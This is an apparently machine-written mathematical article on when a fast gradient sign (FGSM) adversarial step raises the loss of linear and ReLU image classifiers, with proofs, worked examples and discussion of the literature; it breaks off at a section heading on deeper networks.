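# When a fast gradient sign step raises the loss of a ReLU network

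## The fast gradient sign method and ReLU networks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters the input of a trained classifier to increase the classifier's error. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then moves each input coordinate by the same small amount ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient. On an image, each pixel value goes slightly up or down, often by too little for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the method as a quick way to generate adversarial examples, which are inputs that barely differ from correctly classified ones but that the classifier gets wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists it among the white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters.

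The gradient describes how the loss responds to an infinitely small change in the input, but ε is finite, so a step that follows the gradient may not raise the loss. ReLU networks are well suited to studying when the step must raise it, because they are piecewise linear, and within any one piece a short calculation gives the change in output for a given change in input.

### Layers, patterns and regions

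A ReLU network turns a list of n numbers, x, into one score per class. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, and each entry of the result is the pre-activation of one neuron. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative pre-activations by zero and leaves positive ones alone. Starting from h₀ = x,

uₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  hₖ = max(0, uₖ),

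where uₖ holds the pre-activations of layer k and hₖ its outputs. A last layer without a ReLU, z = Vh + c, produces the scores, also known as logits. Convolutional layers fit the same scheme: as Dou, Osher and Wang (2018), in *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks*, point out, a convolution is a linear map once one writes the image as a single long column.

A neuron is on at x if its pre-activation is positive, and off otherwise. The activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on. For a fixed pattern the ReLU does nothing more than multiply some outputs by one and the rest by zero, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, express with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros for each layer. With two hidden layers and diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂, the scores are

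z = Ax + constant,  A = V D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

The matrix A is the local linear map obtained by deleting the network's inactive neurons. Its j-th row, aⱼ, gives the sensitivity of class j's score to each input coordinate.

A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. Each hidden neuron contributes one linear inequality, so the region is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) sets out several conflicting definitions of the term, some of which merge neighbouring patterns when the network computes the same function on both. The one-pattern definition suits FGSM because a proof can then check neurons one at a time. The gradient may not exist on the faces between regions. Those faces have no volume, and theorems usually exclude them by assuming that no pre-activation is exactly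 zero.

This example network is small enough to check by hand, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The neurons have pre-activations x₁ − 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1, and their outputs are r and s. The scores are 2r + s for class 1 and −r + 3s for class 2. At x = (0.6, 0.2) the pre-activations are 0.2 and −0.2, so only the first neuron is on. With s = 0, the scores reduce to 2x₁ − 4x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂, which equal 0.4 and −0.2.

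### From scores to loss

Softmax converts the network's scores zⱼ into probabilities pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). The cross-entropy loss is L = −log p_y, where y is the true class. It is near zero when p_y is near 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

The logit margin m is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, and a negative margin means a wrong prediction. With two classes, the margin determines the loss, L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). With K classes, it only bounds the loss between log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and log(1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵐ), because the remaining classes also receive some of the probability. In the small network, if class 1 is the true class, the margin is 0.6 and the loss is 0.437.

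Inside a linear region, differentiating the loss gives

∇L = Σⱼ pⱼ(aⱼ − a_y).

Following the gradient therefore raises the other classes' scores relative to the true class's score, giving more weight to classes with higher probability. In the example, p₂ is 0.354 and a₂ − a₁ is (−3, 6), so the gradient is about (−1.06, 2.13).

### Deriving the step

Write g for the gradient ∇L at x, and δ for the change to the input. To first order,

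L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. In terms of norms, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where the ℓ∞ norm of a vector is its largest absolute entry. The allowed changes fill a box, and since nothing in a box ties one coordinate to another, the attacker can maximise the sum g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ term by term. The i-th term is largest when δᵢ equals ε with the sign of gᵢ, and it is then worth ε|gᵢ|. Hence

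x' = x + ε·sign(g),

with a first-order gain of ε Σᵢ|gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

The ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute entries, appears because it is the dual of the ℓ∞ norm, meaning that ‖g‖₁ is the most a linear function with gradient g can increase from the center of a box of radius one. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule. If the ℓp norm of δ is at most ε, the first-order gain is ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the Euclidean norm (p = 2), the step is along g itself and the gain is ε‖g‖₂.

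Pixel values also have a legal range, and an attacker can stay within it by clipping x'. The clipped step still solves the linearised problem in each coordinate, but the gain may be less than ε‖g‖₁.

In the small network, ‖g‖₁ is 3.19, so a step of ε = 0.05 should raise the loss by about 0.16. The step moves the input to (0.55, 0.25), where the first neuron is still on and the second is still off, and the loss actually rises by about 0.18.

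Proofs about hidden neurons also need a matrix norm. For a matrix W, ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values, not the largest absolute entry as it is for a vector. If no coordinate of δ exceeds ε in absolute value, no entry of Wδ exceeds ε‖W‖∞ in absolute value, so an attack of size ε moves each first-layer pre-activation by at most ε‖W‖∞. In the small network's first layer, these row sums are 3 and 2, so the pre-activations move by at most 3ε.

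### Why many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a single weight vector w to explain why the method is effective. If w has n entries of average magnitude m, adding ε·sign(w) to the input x shifts the sum w·x by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε.

Random noise shifts w·x much less. If a coin toss decides whether each coordinate moves by +ε or −ε, the shift averages zero, with a standard deviation of ε‖w‖₂. When all the weights have the same size m, this standard deviation is εm√n, and the aligned step's shift is √n times larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs, so the factor is about 55.

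How fast vulnerability grows with dimension is less clear than the formula εmn suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the usual initialisation gives a network's weights a typical size of 1/√n, so the shift grows like √n. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object to the whole argument on the grounds that the score w·x also grows with n and the ratio of shift to score stays constant.

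A large input dimension does not by itself make a classifier fragile, because its effect depends on how the weights align with the image. If the weights match the image's pattern, w·x grows in proportion to n, and Tanay and Griffin are right. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the pixels, w·x grows only like √n for weights of fixed size, and the attack's effect grows faster than w·x. Tanay and Griffin found that enlarging handwritten digits did not make a linear classifier more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images up to 256 pixels per edge and trained a convolutional network at each size. They found that the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew like √n, though strong regularisation broke the trend.

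### Three claims about the step

People who say that FGSM "works" may mean that the loss rises, that the predicted class changes, or that no other perturbation of the same size does more damage. Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that they prove FGSM can fool any convolutional ReLU network within a certain regime. Their theorem for such networks concludes that the loss after the step is at least as high as before, which is a weaker claim because a network can lose confidence and still give the right answer.

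If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability and the prediction is right. If the loss is above log K, where K is the number of classes, some other class has a higher probability and the prediction is wrong. For ten classes, log K is 2.30. Between these two values the prediction can be right or wrong, and it can become wrong while the loss falls. For example, if the first of three classes is the true one and the probabilities change from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.45, 0.54, 0.01), the loss falls from 1.08 to 0.80 but the prediction becomes wrong. Loss and error can also move in opposite directions over a whole test set. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that test error kept falling during training while the cross-entropy on the same test images rose from about the fortieth epoch.

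An FGSM step can raise the loss without being the worst perturbation in the box. Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, meaning that no other perturbation in the box raises the loss more. The two-neuron network shows how this can fail when neurons switch on or off.

| Change to the input (0.6, 0.2) | Neurons on | Scores | Loss | Prediction |
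|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | first | 0.40, −0.20 | 0.437 | class 1 (correct) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | first | 0.10, −0.05 | 0.621 | class 1 (correct) |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 | none | 0, 0 | 0.693 | tie |
| +0.2 on both inputs | second | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.913 | class 2 (wrong) |

At ε = 0.2, the FGSM step switches the first neuron off and ends on a plateau where both scores are zero. Another corner of the same box switches the second neuron on and raises the loss more. The second neuron is off at the starting point, so the gradient there contains no information about it.

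Large networks provide similar evidence. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats the search for the worst perturbation as a maximisation problem and FGSM as a one-step attempt to solve it. Some of the high-loss points it reports had perturbations with a negative inner product with the gradient, so the first-order formula would have predicted a fall in the loss. FGSM also does not look for the smallest change that fools the network. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed to be fast rather than optimal.

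### The linearity hypothesis and multi-step attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". Before 2014, the usual guess was that they came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Engineers favour ReLUs and similar units because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier, but under their hypothesis the same behaviour lets small, aligned changes add up across the layers.

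Their main evidence was that such a crude method worked at all. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits scaled from 0 to 1, it made a maxout network (a piecewise linear relative of the ReLU network) misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. This result about predictions fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the gradient's signs can point in a harmful direction even if the loss bends a good deal along the way.

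Multi-step attacks are a stronger test of whether the loss is linear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a series of smaller gradient-sign steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the input back into the box if it leaves. If the loss were linear across the whole box, a single full-size step would already reach the maximum. In practice PGD is substantially stronger than a single step, so the loss must be nonlinear within the box. PGD can still fail, however. In the two-neuron network the gradient vanishes on the plateau, so PGD started from (0.6, 0.2) would stop there too, which is one reason to restart it from random points.

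Researchers now measure robustness mainly with PGD and AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes both as evaluation tools. FGSM is now used mostly as the fast inner step of adversarial training, which fits a network to attacked inputs. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) found that such a training run on CIFAR-10 took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 seconds with PGD.

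The hypothesis is still disputed. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list it alongside explanations based on predictive but fragile features, the placement of the decision boundary and high-dimensional geometry, and add their own. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism.

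For a ReLU network, part of the hypothesis holds by construction, because the scores are exactly an affine function of the input inside each linear region. The open question is how far from x the scores stay close to that function. The most common attack size on CIFAR images is 8/255 of the pixel range. If a box of that size around x fits inside one region, the affine function gives the scores for every input the attack can reach. If the box spans many regions, the gradient at x remains a good guide only if the neurons that switch on or off within the box change the gradient little.

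## A linear classifier: the loss rises at every step size

A classifier without hidden layers has no neurons to switch on or off, so one affine map gives its scores for every input. Its loss is still nonlinear because softmax and the logarithm are applied to those scores, so the gradient can be quite different at the end of a long step. Dou and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that the untargeted FGSM step nevertheless never lowers the cross-entropy loss of a network that computes softmax(Wx), where W has one row of weights wⱼ per class. That is, L(x') ≥ L(x) for every input, every true class and every ε > 0.

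### The proof by Jensen's inequality

Let α be the vector of signs of the gradient, so that x' = x + εα, and let v = Wα. Class j's score changes at rate vⱼ as ε grows, so the step takes the score from zⱼ to zⱼ + εvⱼ.

The loss rises if the true class y loses probability. The step multiplies the exponential of the true class's score by exp(εv_y), and it multiplies the softmax denominator by a weighted average of such factors, with the original probabilities as weights. So Dou and colleagues need to show that

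exp(εv_y) ≤ Σⱼ pⱼ exp(εvⱼ).

By Jensen's inequality, an average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The right-hand side is therefore at least exp(ε Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ), and it is enough to show that Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ is no smaller than v_y. The difference between them is

Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ − v_y = Σⱼ pⱼ(wⱼ − w_y)·α = ∇L·α.

As in the derivation of the step, ∇L·α equals ‖∇L‖₁, which cannot be negative, and this completes the proof. Tanner (2020) set the theorem as an exercise in *Theories of Deep Learning Problem Sheet 4*, and the solution uses the same argument.

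Dou and colleagues use only the fact that ∇L·α is not negative. If we keep its value instead, the same proof shows that the loss rises by at least ε‖∇L‖₁.

### A shorter proof from convexity

The cross-entropy loss is log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z_y. Its first term, the log-sum-exp function, is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. eCampusOntario's *Log-Sum-Exp (LSE) Function and Properties* proves this using the second derivatives and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A linear classifier's scores are affine in its input x, so the first term is also convex in x. Subtracting z_y, which is affine, preserves convexity, so the loss is a convex function of x.

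A differentiable convex function never falls below its tangent at any point, a fact that Purdue University's *Convex functions* gives as the first-order condition for convexity. Hence, for any change δ,

L(x + δ) ≥ L(x) + ∇L·δ.

For a linear classifier, the first-order gain of ε‖∇L‖₁ is therefore a guaranteed minimum.

The convexity proof is more general than the theorem. It allows biases, which Dou and colleagues leave out of their formula, and it applies to any perturbation that has a positive inner product with the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that an adversarial direction needs only such a positive product and a large enough ε, but for a linear classifier, any such direction raises the loss at every step size. The proof also covers a step clipped to the legal pixel range, because clipping can shorten a coordinate's move but can't reverse it.

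The slope of a convex function along a straight line never decreases, so if the gradient at x is not zero, a larger ε always gives a higher loss. A large enough unclipped step also makes the prediction wrong, because the loss must exceed log K once ε is greater than (log K − L(x))/‖∇L‖₁.

The loss stays the same only when the gradient is zero, because the sign vector is then zero and FGSM does not change the input. Since the loss is convex, it is at its minimum there, so no perturbation can lower it and many would raise it.

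### An upper limit on the rise

The tangent gives no upper limit, but one follows from the exact change in the loss, which is

L(x') − L(x) = log Σⱼ pⱼ exp(ε(vⱼ − v_y)).

Think of vⱼ − v_y as a random quantity X that takes its j-th value with probability pⱼ. Its mean is ‖∇L‖₁, as in the Jensen proof, and the formula is the logarithm of the mean of exp(εX). Hoeffding's lemma, which *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) proves in the form needed here, limits this logarithm. If X always lies between a and b, then

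log E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²(b − a)²/8.

Setting s = ε gives limits on both sides:

ε‖∇L‖₁ ≤ L(x') − L(x) ≤ ε‖∇L‖₁ + (ε²/8)R²,

where R is the range of Wα, its largest entry minus its smallest.

The factor 1/8 comes from the curvature of the loss. Along the step, the second derivative of the loss is the variance of vⱼ under the current probabilities. In deriving Hoeffding's inequality, *Lecture notes* (2020) argues that a variable that stays within an interval of length R has variance at most R²/4, because it is never more than R/2 from the midpoint. Integrating twice over a step of length ε multiplies this bound by ε²/2.

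A curvature term can also be derived from the matrix of derivatives of softmax. In *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, Nair (2025) proved that softmax changes by at most half as much as its input in any ℓp norm, where many earlier papers had assumed a factor of one. This constant gives a curvature term of ε²‖Wα‖₂²/4, which is at least ε²R²/8 and can be much larger because the Euclidean norm also includes changes that raise all the scores equally, which don't affect softmax.

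For a small example, let W be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that the two scores equal the two inputs, and take x = (1, 0) with class 1 as the true class. The probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and the gradient of the loss is (−0.269, 0.269). With ε = 0.5, the step moves the input to (0.5, 0.5), where the two scores are equal. The loss rises from 0.313 to 0.693. This rise of 0.380 lies between the limits of 0.269 and 0.394. Other step sizes from the same point give the following values.

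| ε | Lower limit | Actual rise | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.394 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 1.000 | 1.038 |
| 5 | 2.689 | 8.687 | 15.189 |

At large ε the quadratic term is far too large, and a simpler bound is tighter. No class gains more than εR on the true class, so the loss can't rise by more than εR, which is 10 in the last row.

The lower limit is weakest when the classifier is confident. Suppose x is (10, 0) instead. The loss is about 0.00005 and the gradient is almost as small, so for ε = 5 the lower limit on the rise is only 0.0005, but the step actually ends in a tie, with a loss of 0.693. A tiny gradient is therefore no evidence that an input is safe, because its signs still give a direction that raises the loss, and the loss steepens as the classifier loses confidence.

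### With two classes, no other perturbation does more damage

Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the case of logistic regression. They label the classes −1 and +1 and give class +1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), so the logit margin is y(w·x + b). The gradient of the loss points along −yw, so the FGSM step is −εy·sign(w), which lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. After the step the loss is

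log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

No change within the box can lower the margin further, and the loss depends on nothing else, which is why FGSM is exact here.

Goodfellow and colleagues' formula is correct only for y = +1. They take the sign of the gradient to be −sign(w) for both classes, so for y = −1 their expression subtracts ε‖w‖₁ when it should add it, which would mean that the attack lowers the loss. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give a version that is correct for both labels but omits the bias b.

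Proposition 6 of *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the exactness of FGSM to any convex loss that never increases with the margin. The proof takes the gradient's sign from the weights, which requires the loss to have a non-zero slope at the starting point. Logistic loss always has a non-zero slope, but the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is flat once the margin exceeds 1. FGSM would therefore not move from a margin of 1.5, even if an attack of the same size could reduce the margin to 0.5.

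In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested logistic regression on the 3s and 7s of MNIST, the handwritten digit dataset they also used for their maxout network. The model misclassified 1.6% of the original images. With the same ε of 0.25, its error rate rose to 99%. They argued that such a large ε was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people could still easily read the altered digits.

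Every image of a 3 received the same perturbation, and every 7 received its negative, because the step depends only on the label and the signs of the weights. The pattern had no obvious connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7. Since the step is exact, no attack of this size could have caused an error rate above 99% on that model, and nearly all the images must have had margins below 0.25‖w‖₁.

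The closed form also lets one train against the attack by minimising the loss after the step, without generating any attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. Weight decay penalises large weights however good the predictions are. In the adversarial loss, ‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm, so its effect fades when the margin is well above ε‖w‖₁. The difference was large in their maxout networks on MNIST, which trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. With weight decay, even an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with over 5% error on the training set.

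Feng and Paudice analyse gradient descent on this loss when some linear classifier gets every point of every attack box right. They prove that for any constant learning rate, the weights turn towards the direction that gives the largest worst-case margin. They also construct datasets on which the loss goes up infinitely often, whereas in ordinary logistic regression it settles into a steady decline. These increases come from updates to the weights, and the inner attack remains exact for any fixed weights.

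### With more classes, the step can pick the wrong corner

A convex function on a box reaches its maximum at a corner, and FGSM moves to a corner whenever every gradient entry is non-zero. With three or more classes, that may not be the corner where the loss is highest. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a single perturbation usually can't align with the weight vectors of all the classes at once. The gradient at x gives more weight to the wrong classes that are already probable, but a less probable one may gain faster over a long step.

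A linear classifier with one input x gives the true class a score of 0, the first rival x − 1 and the second rival −3x − 3. At x = 0 the prediction is correct and the loss is 0.349. The gradient is positive because the first rival is more than three times as probable as the second, so FGSM with ε = 2 moves to x = 2, where the loss is 1.313. A step in the opposite direction, to x = −2, would have raised the loss to 3.051.

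A suboptimal corner can still make a classifier fail on almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a softmax classifier with no hidden layers on all ten MNIST digits, again with ε = 0.25, and its error rate reached 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%. Theorem 3.1 applies to this model, but it guarantees only that no image's loss fell.

### Steps towards a chosen class

An attacker may want one particular wrong answer, say class t. Targeted FGSM uses the loss Lₜ that the network would have if t were the true class, and steps against the gradient to reduce it:

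x' = x − ε·sign(∇Lₜ).

Convexity is now a disadvantage for the attacker, who wants to lower the loss Lₜ. Because the loss never falls below its tangent, the step can lower it by at most ε‖∇Lₜ‖₁, and may not lower it at all. A long step can pass the minimum and end where the loss is higher than at the start.

This happens with a single input x and class scores of 0, x and 2x when the target is the middle class. The target loss is log(e⁻ˣ + 1 + eˣ), which is symmetric about its minimum at x = 0. From x = 1, a targeted step with ε = 3 moves left to x = −2 and raises the target loss from 1.408 to 2.143.

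Theorem 4.1 of Dou and colleagues rules out such overshooting for small steps. It assumes that no entry of the gradient is zero, and it guarantees that the target loss does not rise if ε is less than

minᵢ (1/‖W‖∞) log(1 + |gᵢ| / Σⱼ pⱼ|wⱼᵢ − wₜᵢ|),

where g is the gradient of the target loss and i runs over the input coordinates. A step of size ε changes each score by at most ε‖W‖∞, which limits the change in each exponential and so in each entry of the gradient. Below the stated limit, no entry changes sign between x and x'. The return trip from x' to x is then an ordinary untargeted FGSM step with t as the true class, and by the argument for Theorem 3.1 the loss can't fall on the way back. It therefore can't have risen on the way out.

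The limit is smaller than it needs to be. In the three-score example it is 0.283, while by symmetry any ε below 2 lowers the target loss. The fraction in the formula never exceeds one, so the limit is never larger than log 2/‖W‖∞, about 0.69/‖W‖∞. With two classes it equals that value, although no limit is needed there, because the target loss depends only on the margin and keeps falling as the step grows. The minimum over coordinates also weakens the theorem for images, because one pixel where the classes' contributions to the gradient nearly cancel can bring the limit close to zero, even if that pixel hardly affects the loss.

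Hoeffding's lemma gives an alternative. Applied to a downhill step, it shows that the target loss falls whenever

ε < 8‖∇Lₜ‖₁/R²,

with R again the range of the score changes per unit of ε. In the example this allows any ε below 1.15. The norm adds up all the coordinates, so a single weak one does little harm. This limit is worse than Theorem 4.1's when the target class already has nearly all the probability, because ‖∇Lₜ‖₁ is then close to zero.

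The attacker also wants the classifier to choose the target class, and lowering the target loss does not guarantee that. Dou and colleagues claim in their abstract that targeted FGSM can make a ReLU network assign any image to any prescribed class within a certain regime. Theorem 4.1 does not prove this even for a linear classifier, and the three-score example shows that it can be impossible. The middle score x lies between 0 and 2x for every input, so the middle class never has the strictly highest score, and its loss never drops below log 3.

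Dou and colleagues saw a turning point when they attacked ResNet56, a 56-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with ten targeted steps per image to make it classify cats as dogs. The success rate rose with the step size up to about ε = 0.015 and then declined. In their untargeted test on the same network, with one step per image, accuracy fell steadily as ε grew to 0.1. Overshooting would produce this contrast, but the evidence is weak because the targeted attack took ten steps rather than one, and in a deep network the local linear map can change along the way.

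## A ReLU network whose neurons keep their signs

The loss of a network with hidden layers is generally not a convex function of the input, so the tangent at x is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. But whether an FGSM step raises the loss depends only on its values at two inputs, x and x'. If the same neurons are on at both, the same affine map gives both sets of scores, and the result for linear classifiers carries over. We still need to find how large ε can be before a neuron changes sign.

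### One hidden layer

Theorem 3.2 of Dou and colleagues concerns a network that computes softmax(Vσ(Wx)), where σ is the ReLU, W holds the weights of the hidden layer and V those of the output layer. Write |Wx|min for the smallest absolute value among the pre-activations. If no pre-activation is zero and

ε < |Wx|min / ‖W‖∞,

then the loss after the FGSM step is at least as high as before.

The proof first shows that no neuron changes sign. An attack of size ε moves each pre-activation by at most ε‖W‖∞, which is less than |Wx|min by the condition. Each pre-activation therefore moves by less than its distance from zero.

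Since the same neurons are on at x and x', the network has the same local linear map A at both points, and its scores are Ax and Ax'. The gradient at x depends only on the scores near x, so the network and the linear classifier softmax(Ax) have the same gradient there. FGSM therefore takes the same step on both. This step can't lower the linear classifier's loss, so it can't lower the network's loss either.

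Tanner set this theorem as an exercise too, but gave students the fact about the signs and asked only for the rest. The theorem leaves out biases, but the proof works equally well with pre-activations Wx + b, because a bias stays the same when the input moves.

The sign argument applies to every perturbation in the box, so it proves more than the theorem states. The loss is convex on the whole box, so the FGSM step raises it by at least ε‖∇L‖₁, which is positive whenever the gradient is not zero. With two classes, FGSM also finds the perturbation in the box that raises the loss most.

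The theorem needs its assumption that no pre-activation is zero, as a network with two inputs and three hidden neurons shows. The pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and x₂ − x₁, and the neurons' outputs are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The true class scores h₁ − h₂ + 3h₃ and the other class always scores zero. At x = (1, 1) the third pre-activation is zero. Software usually takes the slope of the ReLU at zero to be zero, so this neuron contributes nothing to the computed gradient, and the step goes to (1 − ε, 1 + ε), where the third neuron is on. The margin grows from 0 to 4ε for ε up to 1 and stays positive for larger ε, so a step of any size, however small, lowers the loss.

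### The exact stability radius

The threshold in Theorem 3.2 divides the smallest pre-activation by the largest row sum, although the two may belong to different neurons. Treating each neuron separately gives the exact stability radius of a network with one hidden layer:

r(x) = minⱼ |uⱼ| / ‖wⱼ‖₁,

where uⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j and wⱼ is its row of W. For any ε below r(x), every neuron keeps its sign throughout the box. For any ε above it, the neuron with the smallest ratio changes sign at one corner of the box, the one where each coordinate has moved by ε in the direction that pushes uⱼ towards zero.

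The two-neuron network from the first section has pre-activations 0.2 and −0.2 at x = (0.6, 0.2), and row sums 3 and 2. The ratios are 0.067 and 0.1, so the radius is 0.067. The theorem's threshold has the same value in this case because the neuron with the larger row sum also limits the radius.

That agreement depends on how the weights are scaled. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). Doing this to the first neuron changes its pre-activation to 2 and its row sum to 30. The exact radius is still 0.067, but the theorem's threshold drops to 0.2/30, or 0.0067. A user who computes the threshold may conclude that the guarantee has almost vanished, even though the classifier has not changed.

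Both numbers cover every perturbation in the box, but FGSM moves in only one direction, the sign vector α of the gradient. Along this direction, the pre-activation of neuron j changes at the rate wⱼ·α. The first neuron to switch is the one with the smallest |uⱼ|/|wⱼ·α| among those whose pre-activations are moving towards zero. In the two-neuron network, the step lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount. The second neuron's pre-activation is x₁ + x₂ − 1, so it stays constant, even though another perturbation of size just over 0.1 would switch the neuron on.

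On images, wⱼ·α can be much smaller than ‖wⱼ‖₁. If a neuron has n weights of equal size whose signs are unrelated to α, it is typically about √n times smaller. For a CIFAR-10 image, this is the factor of 55 found earlier for random noise. However, the signs in α come from the network's own weights, so they are at least partly related to the weights of every neuron that affects the scores.

*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) proves that if the end point of a straight move satisfies the activation pattern of the starting point, the network is linear along the whole move. This is because linear regions are convex, and a straight line can't leave a convex set and come back. One extra run of the network, on x', therefore shows whether the theorem applies to a particular step, and a binary search over ε finds the longest step in that direction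 to which it applies.

### A network that the step never fools

The loss can fall beyond the stability radius. One example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons with pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁. The score of class 1 is the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the score of class 2 is always zero. At most one neuron is on at a time, so the score of class 1 is |x₁ − x₂|. If class 1 is the true class, this is also the logit margin.

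At x = (0.5, 0), both pre-activations have absolute value 0.5 and both row sums are 2, so the stability radius is 0.25. The loss falls as x₁ − x₂ grows, so FGSM lowers x₁ and raises x₂. After a step of size ε, the margin is |0.5 − 2ε|.

| ε | Input after the step | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
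| 1 | (−0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.201 |

Up to the radius, the loss behaves as it does for a linear classifier. At ε = 0.25 it has risen by 0.219, which is within the limits of 0.189 and 0.220 given by the previous section's formula for the local linear map. The limits still hold at the radius itself because the scores are continuous. Beyond the radius, the first neuron is off and the second is on, and a longer step makes the network more confident in the right answer. Every ε above 0.5 leaves the loss below its starting value. The larger box still contains (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.693, so a shorter step in the same direction would have raised the loss more.

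No perturbation of any size can make this network misclassify an input of class 1, because an absolute value is never negative. An attacker can at most force a tie, and adding a constant of 0.1 to the score of class 1 rules out ties too. Yet the network satisfies the assumptions of Theorem 3.2 at every input with x₁ ≠ x₂, and the loss does rise for small ε, as the theorem states. A guaranteed rise in the loss therefore doesn't support the claim in Dou and colleagues' abstract that FGSM can fool any convolutional ReLU network.

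### When the prediction changes as well

A wrong answer requires a further condition, on the logit margin. For each wrong class j, let mⱼ be the score of the true class minus the score of class j. Within one linear region this difference is affine in the input, so an FGSM step lowers it by exactly ε(aⱼ − a_y)·α, where aⱼ and a_y are rows of the local linear map. The step makes the prediction wrong if, for at least one class j,

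ε(aⱼ − a_y)·α > mⱼ.

With two classes, α is the sign vector of aⱼ − a_y, and the left side becomes ε‖aⱼ − a_y‖₁. A step that stays within the stability radius r(x) and also changes the prediction must then satisfy

mⱼ / ‖aⱼ − a_y‖₁ < ε < r(x).

Such an ε exists only if the margin is small enough compared with the radius.

Suppose we add a constant of 0.2 to the score of class 2 in the |x₁ − x₂| network. The hidden layer doesn't change, so the stability radius is still 0.25, but the margin at (0.5, 0) is now 0.3. The lower limit on ε becomes 0.3/2 = 0.15, and a step of 0.2 takes the margin to −0.1. The attack succeeds for every ε between 0.15 and 0.35, but at 0.4 the prediction is correct again.

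The stability radius measures only how far the input can move before the gradient changes. Lee and colleagues distinguish stable gradients from robustness to adversarial examples, because a stable gradient can be large or small, and a large one is likely to help an attacker whether it is stable or not.

Croce and colleagues compare two distances from an input. The first is the distance to the decision boundary, computed as if the local linear map held everywhere. In the ℓ∞ norm, it is the smallest value of mⱼ/‖aⱼ − a_y‖₁ over the wrong classes. The second is the distance to the edge of the linear region, which is the stability radius. If the decision boundary is nearer, its distance is exactly the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. They count a tie between classes as a change of class, so their theorem is consistent with the original |x₁ − x₂| network, where both distances equal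 0.25.

If the edge of the region is nearer than the decision boundary, no perturbation smaller than the stability radius changes the class. For a correctly classified input of this kind, the condition in Theorem 3.2 that guarantees a rise in the loss therefore also guarantees that the prediction stays correct. The theorem doesn't cover any step that makes the prediction wrong.

With more than two classes, FGSM may miss a nearby decision boundary even when the edge of the region is far away, because the gradient mixes the directions of several wrong classes. The previous section's sufficient condition for a wrong prediction, ε above (log K − L(x))/‖∇L‖₁, still holds within the stability radius, but for a confident network this threshold can be far larger than the step needed.

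### Deeper networks
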